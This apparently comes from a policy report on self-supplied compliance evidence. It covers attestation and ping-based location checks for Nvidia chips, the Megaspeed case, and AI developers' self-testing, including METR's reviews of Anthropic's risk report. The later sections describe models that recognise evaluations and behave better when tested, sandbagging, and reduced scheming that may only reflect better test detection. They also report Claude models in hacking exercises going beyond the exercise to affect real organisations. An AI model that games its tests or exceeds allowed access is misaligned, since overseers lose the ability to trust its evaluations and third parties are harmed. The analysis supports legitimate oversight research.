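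The main problem in Gujarat seems to have been a lack of effort and honesty, since the same audit firms reported more accurately once their incentives changed. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether independence helps a reviewer find a subtle design fault. The FAA engineers who reviewed MCAS did not depend on Boeing for their pay, and they still missed its dangers.

Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms. A regulator with two or three manufacturers to oversee cannot assign checkers at random on that scale, and most of the qualified people may have worked for one of them. Pollution is also easy to observe repeatedly, while a dangerous software fault may appear only in rare conditions. A back-check of a fifth of the evidence could miss such a fault for years. And if the software can detect a test, as Volkswagen's could, a back-check may only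 reproduce the first misleading result.

The Gujarat results apply best to physical measurements that someone else can repeat, such as a third party's estimate of a chip's location. Even for these, early gains may not last. The trial ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

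## Evidence from AI chips when the chipmaker holds the keys

A third party can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. But the timing is useful only if the replies came from the right chip, and the third party depends on the chipmaker for that.

Governments want this evidence mainly to enforce export rules. To limit China's access to technology with military uses, the United States introduced broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Smugglers have repeatedly evaded the controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

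Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a chip from the American firm Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. An American official wants to confirm that the chip is in the permitted country and runs approved firmware, the built-in software that controls it.

### How a chip identifies itself and its firmware

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce an attestation covering their identity and firmware, roughly as follows:

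1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip its own private key, which is meant never to leave the chip.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that this key belongs to a genuine chip. A further certificate covers the key that signed the first one, and so on up to Nvidia's root key.
3. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the firmware it loads. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file.
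4. A program called a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes and returns them, so an old answer will not do.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the root key and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with reference values, which are the hashes Nvidia has published for its approved firmware.

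Let *n* be the random number, *m* the hashes from the chip and *r* the reference values. The chip returns *m* and a signature on the pair (*n*, *m*). The verifier accepts the chip only if the signature matches the chip's certified key, the certificates lead to the root key, and *m* = *r*.

A customer who alters the firmware changes *m*, so the comparison fails. But the system offers no protection against whoever holds the root key, since they could issue a valid certificate for any device.

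The device key also has to stay secret. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as impossible to extract and its signatures as impossible to forge, but GeoComply sells location verification. A smuggler would have physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with such access could potentially extract the key.

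### How a ping limits a chip's location

Satellite positioning does not suit this task, because the signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through data centre walls. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the main alternative, which uses "landmark" servers at known places around the world. A landmark pings the chip and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

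Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 8 ms, the signal spent at most 4 ms travelling each way:

200 km/ms × 8 ms ÷ 2 = 800 km

The chip is therefore within 800 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay. A cautious checker would allow for faster links by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 1,200 km.

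Either figure rules out China if the server is in Kuala Lumpur, which is well over 1,500 km from the nearest Chinese territory. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under 2 ms to rule out China, and neither figure is low enough. The location of the servers therefore matters as much as how accurately they measure time.

A slow reply does not show that a chip has moved, because the network may have been busy. Someone then has to try again or send an inspector. The chip also needs time to compute its signature. If the official subtracts that time, the estimate is tighter, but the obvious source for the figure is the chipmaker. If Nvidia said that signing takes at least 2 ms, the 800 km would shrink to 600 km, and the official would be relying on Nvidia's word for the difference. Subtracting nothing avoids that reliance but leaves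 a larger circle.

Even a well-run system can only narrow a chip's location to about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

### Where the official depends on Nvidia

The table applies the five steps from a rule to a verdict to the chip in Malaysia.

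| Step | What happens | What rests on Nvidia's word |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Nvidia decides which firmware the chip hashes; whoever runs the landmarks decides where to put them | That the hashes cover all the firmware that matters |
| Measuring | The chip computes the hashes; a landmark times the reply | The hashes, and the timing too if Nvidia runs the landmark |
| Recording and reporting | The chip signs its answer with the device key | That the key belongs to this chip and no one has copied it |
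| Judging the result | A verifier compares the hashes with the reference values, and the distance with the permitted area | The certificates, the list of revoked ones and the reference values |
| Checking again | Someone repeats the ping or visits the site | The findings, if the visitors work for Nvidia |

An official who runs her own landmark can be sure, without relying on Nvidia, that some device answered within 8 ms. She can identify the device only through Nvidia's certificates, and she has no independent measurement of its firmware.

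The claim about a chip's location and firmware also leaves out who is using it. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip used this way can still be in the right country with the right firmware.

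### Firmware that gives the right answer and behaves otherwise

An attestation identifies the firmware on a chip but does not describe what the firmware does. If a chipmaker wrote and approved firmware that followed a rule only during checks, the signatures would be genuine and the hash on the chip would match the reference value, because the company computed both hashes from the same file. An independent verifier could repeat the check daily and pass the chip every time, just as the EPA's laboratory passed Volkswagen's diesels.

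This is the counterpart of Volkswagen's defeat device, and in one respect it would be easier to build, because a chip receives an explicit request for an attestation. Volkswagen's software had to detect a test from distance, time and steering.

Nobody has shown that Nvidia or any other chipmaker has cheated in this way, and for location checks it is hard to see why one would. Volkswagen cheated because full emission control made its cars worse for the buyer, whereas answering a location check barely affects a chip's performance. The comparison with Volkswagen would be stronger under a rule that slowed chips down or limited how many could work together, since some buyers would pay a lot to get that performance back.

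Firmware can also behave differently from its description because of an honest mistake. An attestation would not reveal this either, because the mistake would be in the approved version.

### Nvidia's inspection of its own customer

Boeing's employees judged whether their employer's designs met the rules. The closest parallel among chipmakers is Nvidia's practice of sending its own staff to judge whether its customers still have the chips they bought, which relies on people rather than cryptography.

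Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was one such customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence to support claims of diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some of the equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's top lawyer halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of them.

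At the hearing, a senator said that in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked for records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list the following month. Asked when Nvidia had told the department about this decision, Huang said he did not know the details.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Those imports do not show that any chips went to China. The Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but no court has decided the matter.

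Huang had said for years that he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In a statement to House members on 1 December 2026, he wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge". Curi (2026) reports in *Willful blindness* that, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Huang answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". The chairman argued that if Huang truly did not know, he had been wilfully blind.

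Nvidia's staff, like Boeing's representatives, had a commercial reason to find nothing.

The parallel with Boeing is weaker in two ways. Nvidia's inspectors did not act with the regulator's authority, as Boeing's representatives did, and Commerce remained free to ignore their findings. Nvidia also eventually acted against the customer, while Boeing took no comparable action over the single sensor. The cases would be closer if, as alleged, a Commerce inquiry into Megaspeed stopped after Nvidia became involved. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that allegation third-hand, by way of MIT Technology Review and The New York Times.

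CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has responded by hiring an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. The firm may do the job well, but the company under suspicion chose it and pays it.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Senate version required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

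*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The Secretary would choose the kind of mechanism after consulting three other departments, and firms would have to supply it.

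Any one of a wide range of options is enough, including site inspections, company statements and ping-based checks. An official who accepted a company's statement would be in the same position as California's regulators were when they accepted Audi's false assurance.

Companies might keep most control even under the ping-based option. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, describes a system in which companies run the verification and notify the government once they have confirmed a diversion. It also stresses that the bill contains no "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. Leaving verification to companies protects customers' privacy, but the government would not hear of a suspicious chip until the company that sold it had decided the suspicion was justified.

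Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill requires "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones. Announced visits let PIP hide its unapproved gel.

The bill's wording on feasibility may matter more, because the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the bill becomes law. The less a chipmaker seems able to do at that point, the less Commerce can demand. A chipmaker's own account of what its chips can do would therefore become a kind of compliance evidence that outsiders would find hard to check.

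That account is already in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) gives the original article's date as 12 November. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm Foster's account.

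Foster supports the bill, and he conceded that Nvidia "never put anything in writing". The two statements also don't strictly contradict each other, because an engineer can be sure that a chip can answer a ping and still doubt that a worldwide system would work reliably. But other evidence supports Foster's basic point. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also objects that the trade associations want proof at global scale before anyone deploys the system, which nobody can provide without deploying it.

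In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put this bill and two other measures on chip exports into the annual defence bill. Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in mid-November, with the final text due in December. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

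### Nvidia's own tracking tool

By December 2025, Nvidia had built software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that customers would install themselves. According to The American Bazaar, the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, with about the same precision as other internet-based services.

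In that arrangement, Nvidia controls the chip, the key, the reference values and the clock. The customer decides whether to take part, and a smuggler would not install the update.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (newer companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Nvidia will also continue its own visits to customers. It has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and is considering outside candidates.

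Making the tool compulsory for neoclouds removes its most obvious weakness there, but Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, while the estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 was more than four times as high. Other buyers are also exempt from the requirement. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group that traces illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through purchases by universities and through intermediaries in South-East Asia, and neither route has to involve a neocloud.

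A compliance officer who reports to the board may be harder to overrule than one who reports to the sales department. But the officer will still work for Nvidia, as the managers of Boeing's ODA unit worked for Boeing.

### A third party to run the servers

The most detailed alternative comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It compares methods of locating chips by how easy their results are to verify, how accurate and secure they are, and how well they hold up when repeated. The paper favors a central system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and rates this as more robust than inventory records, video inspections or asking customers to mail in chips for examination. Pings also cost less than inspections alone and scale better as the number of chips grows.

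CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Its proposal also makes a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a chip could go missing because two owners each thought the other was tracking it. The responsible body could be BIS, a third party or the chip designer, so CSET does not exclude chipmakers from every role.

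At first, each firm could use whatever method it preferred. After a trial period, BIS would impose the best method or keep the choice open. This would give the industry the testing at scale that its associations want. But during the trial, firms would choose what to measure, and they might grow attached to methods that suit them.

CSET describes the cost of its plan as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's plan would cost more because it also needs inspectors and a certified operator. For comparison, the chips that Megaspeed imported after Nvidia stopped selling to it were worth $787 million.

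CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks their shortcomings have had too little attention. In the table of five steps, CSET's proposed third party would take over the timing and some of the judging, but Nvidia would still supply the device keys, certificates and reference values.

### When the customer is the cheat

In the Volkswagen and Boeing cases, only the manufacturer was in a position to mislead the regulator. When chips are smuggled, the cheat is probably a buyer or middleman who wants to deceive both the chipmaker and the government. The chipmaker's control of a secret key that the buyer cannot access therefore helps the regulator.

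The best reason for leaving verification to the chipmaker is that Nvidia already understands the hardware, sends updates to customers and can stop supplying any that look suspicious. Its chips can already collect much of the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An outside organisation would need time to develop the same expertise, and giving it sensitive data about data centres would create a second target for spies.

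But a chipmaker has mixed motives for helping to prevent diversion. Nvidia receives the same price for a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shanghai, and it can lose a customer by investigating thoroughly. It may want to know about a smuggler who could get it fined, but still prefer not to look closely at a large buyer with a plausible story. Boeing had a much stronger interest in preventing crashes than Nvidia has in preventing diversion, and that interest did not make Boeing re-examine MCAS.

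Outsiders can also check much of the evidence using only Nvidia's public certificates, without seeing the root key. A third party can therefore run the landmark servers, time the chips' responses and decide when to send an inspector, while Nvidia keeps protecting the keys from smugglers.

A location ping can show that a chip is nowhere near China, which is what the official in the example wanted to know, but it doesn't show who owns the server or who is using it. Some critics think none of this is worth attempting. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers within complicated infrastructure and a location means little without that context.

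### Checks that do not rely on the chipmaker

Road tests exposed Volkswagen because anyone could rent a car and measure its exhaust. A researcher can also buy or rent a chip, but examining it won't show where missing chips have gone. Nobody offers those chips for inspection, so outsiders have to look for them in other ways.

Physical inspection is the most direct check. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips but 200 are missing. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips, picked at random from the list of serial numbers, has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If the inspector asks for 200, the chance is 98%. This assumes that the customer cannot put any chips off limits. If all the missing chips were supposedly in boxes that the inspector could not open, checking every chip outside the boxes would not reveal that any were missing. A refusal to open boxes is therefore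 a serious warning sign, even when everything visible is in order.

Inspectors who read serial numbers off the hardware do not have to trust Nvidia's keys, but they do need sales records from Nvidia or the dealers to know which chips should be there. Inspections cost more than pings and require permission from the country where the chips are. They are most useful when pings or other evidence have already narrowed the search.

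Trade records are one source of such evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country, so the gap cannot prove smuggling. But the records don't depend on the chipmaker, and they resemble the purchase records that could have exposed PIP. They are also relevant to Nvidia's statement in October 2026 that diversion was insignificant, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

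American authorities have tried something closer to a road test by hiding tracking devices in shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which relays a Reuters report. A hidden tracker measures location without the seller or the buyer knowing, but it covers only the shipments that officials already suspect and provides no information about firmware.

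For firmware, outsiders need to see the code. If a chipmaker published the source code, and outsiders could compile it and get the same hash, they could learn from *m* = *r* what the firmware does as well as who approved it. Someone would still have to read the code carefully, because a bulk search like the one for Volkswagen's device finds only cheats of a known form. Publication would also expose trade secrets and might help attackers find weaknesses. A chipmaker could instead show the code to an accredited laboratory, which would issue its own reference values. In both cases, the official must still trust the circuits that compute the hash, because no published code can guarantee that those circuits are trustworthy.

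An independent verifier is easier to arrange but achieves less. It prevents the chipmaker from hiding a failed check or approving a favoured customer without a proper one. However, a verifier that uses Nvidia's certificates and reference values will repeat any error in them.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without a stored key, using small physical differences in their hardware. In small-scale tests, they recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy. If an outside body recorded these differences when the chips were sold, it could later recognise the chips without relying on the root key. Recognising millions of chips, at different temperatures and after years of wear, is much harder than what they tested.

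### Governments that trust neither side

An American regulator can fine Nvidia or refuse it a licence. China's government cannot rely on that threat, and it has reason to suspect the regulator as well as the company. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives over American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia responded to such fears by opposing built-in kill switches and backdoors, which it called permanent flaws and "a gift to hackers", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A location check requires neither, but a foreign customer cannot easily confirm that the firmware contains only the check.

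CSET's third party would not solve this problem, because BIS would certify it. The same problem would arise if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and each had to show that it was complying. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe a message that depends on an American company's root key, and American inspectors would have little reason to believe one from a Huawei chip.

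When the chipmaker holds the keys, measurements from outside the chip are more suitable than evidence from the chip itself. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) considers an operator who must prove to an auditor that a cluster of chips ran no undeclared work. It bases the proof on the data that enters and leaves the cluster, so the auditor does not have to trust the chips. Each side could in principle inspect or build the recording equipment, which is far simpler than an AI chip.

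A power meter gives even cruder evidence. If each of 10,000 chips needs 1.4 kW at full load, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site should draw about 14 MW when it is busy. A steady 7 MW would mean that no more than half the chips could be working at full load. The reading doesn't show whether the others are idle or missing, or what the working ones are computing. But either government can read the meter without the chipmaker's permission, provided the operator lets it in.

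## Evidence from AI developers who test their own models

To predict what an AI model will do once people start using it, which a power meter cannot show, governments and the public rely mostly on tests that the developer designs and runs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published such evidence in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which rates the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as low. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Because outside evaluators have since reviewed parts of it, the report is a good case for tracing a developer's claim of safety from the choice of tests to the checks on a model in use.

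### How a developer's safety claim comes about

Anthropic decides which dangers to consider, which tests to run for each and what result would be reassuring. The EPA published a schedule that every car manufacturer had to follow, but nothing comparable exists for the most serious AI risks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

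The number of times a test is repeated can also affect whether it reveals a problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set Claude Mythos 5 the same kind of hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, a tester who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

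Developers run most of the tests themselves, though others sometimes build them. One partner built the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into outside systems four times. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The developer then writes the report, and may write two versions. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, as was Boeing's description of MCAS as part of speed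 trim, but both made what they described sound less important.

Anthropic also judges whether its evidence is good enough. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, and that the report did not adequately support it. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

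A company can also reorganise the staff who make these judgements. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, OpenAI's own staff still assess the risks.

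After release, the developer holds the records of what the model does. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, this led Anthropic to revise upward an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's first search for the hacking incidents was also incomplete. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Preparing for outside review had therefore improved the evidence before METR read any of it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment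 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found no other case as serious.

### A defeat device without an engineer

Ferrara adapts the legal idea of a defeat device from cars to AI models. Let *M* be a model and φ the score that a test uses to decide whether it passes. The model contains a defeat device if some property π of its input meets three conditions:

1. The property distinguishes tests from real use: *P*_test(π) ≠ *P*_use(π).
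2. The model behaves differently when the property is present, *M*(· | π = 1) ≠ *M*(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its developer has declared that π triggers the change.
3. The change improves the test score by at least some positive amount Δ: *E*_test[φ(*M*)] − *E*_use[φ(*M*)] ≥ Δ > 0.

The property could be a multiple-choice format, an instruction that mentions monitoring, or a combination of clues that no person would notice. It does not have to identify tests perfectly. Imagine a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't, and that suspects a test in 80% of test prompts but only 10% of real ones. Its refusal rates are then:

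In tests: 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%

In use: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 90% = 90.9%

The model complies with dangerous requests more than three times as often in use (9.1%) as in the tests (2.8%).

A good score here means any result that helps the model pass. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test for dangerous abilities, therefore also meets the third condition. Ferrara excludes a model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test, since the refusal is not hidden. The definition also excludes models that merely perform worse on unfamiliar material.

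If the definition of a defeat device requires concealment, a developer could publish a warning that its model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, and the model would arguably no longer contain a defeat device, although it would be just as dangerous. The American rules for cars avoid this problem because disclosing an auxiliary device does not make it legal.

### The Llama 4 Maverick leaderboard

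Ferrara's clearest commercial example involves LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", which briefly ranked second. Meta released a different model to the public as Llama 4 Maverick. A few days later LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy had not matched what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules.

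Ferrara treats the arrangement as one system, in which the discriminator was the routing of LMArena's questions to the experimental version and the swap was the use of a different model. This fits the formula, but neither model had to recognise a test. A closer comparison may be the coffee-pot maker who builds one pot with special care and sends it to the laboratory. The label "Experimental" was a partial disclosure, though a reader could easily have assumed that the released model would perform the same.

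This kind of substitution is fairly easy to catch when anyone can download the released model, as with Meta's. Outsiders could compare it with the leaderboard version, much as the West Virginia team could rent a Volkswagen. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders have to trust that the version they test is the one other customers get. Comparing versions also doesn't help if the same model behaves differently in tests and in use.

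### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83, which means that it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the people in the study scored 0.92.

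That experiment shows only that a model can tell a test from real use when asked. To work like a defeat device, the model must also act on that difference. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 provides some evidence of this. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

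Researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But they found that the model broke the rules less when it thought it was being tested. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model getting better at spotting tests, and it is hard to tell how much.

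These models are more than a year old, and later ones are far more capable. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also accepts that some forms of "context-dependent misalignment", in which a model behaves badly only in some circumstances, may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A Volkswagen that stayed in test mode on the road polluted less than the company intended but had extra wear. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do more harm, because it treats a real company's servers as part of an exercise.

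### Why an honest developer can be misled

Volkswagen's engineers stored the test schedules in the car, and their supervisors knew why. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. During training, a developer rewards good behaviour in many artificial situations, many of which resemble the tests it will run later. Both the training situations and the tests may contain a tidy scenario, an obvious temptation or an unlikely amount of relevant evidence. Training can teach the model to behave well in general or only when those clues are present, because both earn the same reward. Ferrara therefore argues that a model's score on any test resembling its training partly measures how well it detects tests.

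The two lessons also look the same to the developer if it judges the result only with more tests of the same kind. If it publishes the good scores, its evidence is wrong in the same way as Volkswagen's, but the developer has made an honest error.

Investigators could look for emails and documents left by Volkswagen's engineers, but no such records exist when a model learns to recognise tests by accident. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Ferrara proposes changing one kind of clue at a time, such as the format of the question or the apparent identity of the user, and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. California's regulators did something similar when they repeated one phase of the official test on a Volkswagen. The method works only for clues that the investigator thinks to vary.

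Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, which outsiders usually don't have. But a model's worst behaviour may be too rare to appear in a sample of those records.

### Whether the term implies guilt

To most people, "defeat device" suggests a fraud like Volkswagen's, so applying the term to behavior that a model learned in training may accuse a developer of something it did not do. Ferrara intends some of this accusatory tone, describing the term as normatively loaded and arguing that a difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use should count as a possible breach of the developer's duties.

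Car emissions law only partly supports the objection. Neither the American nor the European definition of a defeat device mentions deceit, but the English High Court read the European one as requiring a purpose related to the test. It is unclear whether a habit that nobody chose could have such a purpose.

The term also covers very different kinds of behaviour. Ferrara applies it both to a model that has memorised benchmark questions from its training data and to one that hides its abilities from monitors. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that many studies describing misaligned AI in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. A gap in scores can have an ordinary explanation, which an investigator should rule out first.

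"Defeat device" is a useful name for the mechanism if it leaves open whether the developer made an honest error or concealed what it knew.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the part of the August report on models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After the company commented, METR changed only minor wording and details of method.

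The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

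A reader of the public report was in somewhat the same position as the FAA engineers who reviewed MCAS. Both had a document that supported the manufacturer's conclusion but lacked details the company had that would have weakened their confidence. However, Anthropic showed its unflattering examples to METR, while Boeing has no record of giving the FAA the result of its 10-second simulator test.

METR's agreement is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a finding that a model is safe due to its limited abilities may not hold for the next model. Some of Boeing's safety documents for MCAS similarly became outdated after the 2016 redesign.

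Unlike Boeing's authorized representatives, METR's reviewers do not work for the developer. The FAA could block sales of the MAX by withholding a certificate, but METR's reviewers cannot stop a release, and Anthropic needed nothing from METR to release a model.

### More access, less published evidence

The three reviewers took on the October review before Anthropic announced wider access for METR, and they worked without that access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It also wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

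METR's first assessment with high access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no fee. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

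In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. When a developer both writes and applies a threshold, a borderline result can easily be judged in its favor.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR learned more from the deeper access, but the public has to take much of its reasoning on trust.

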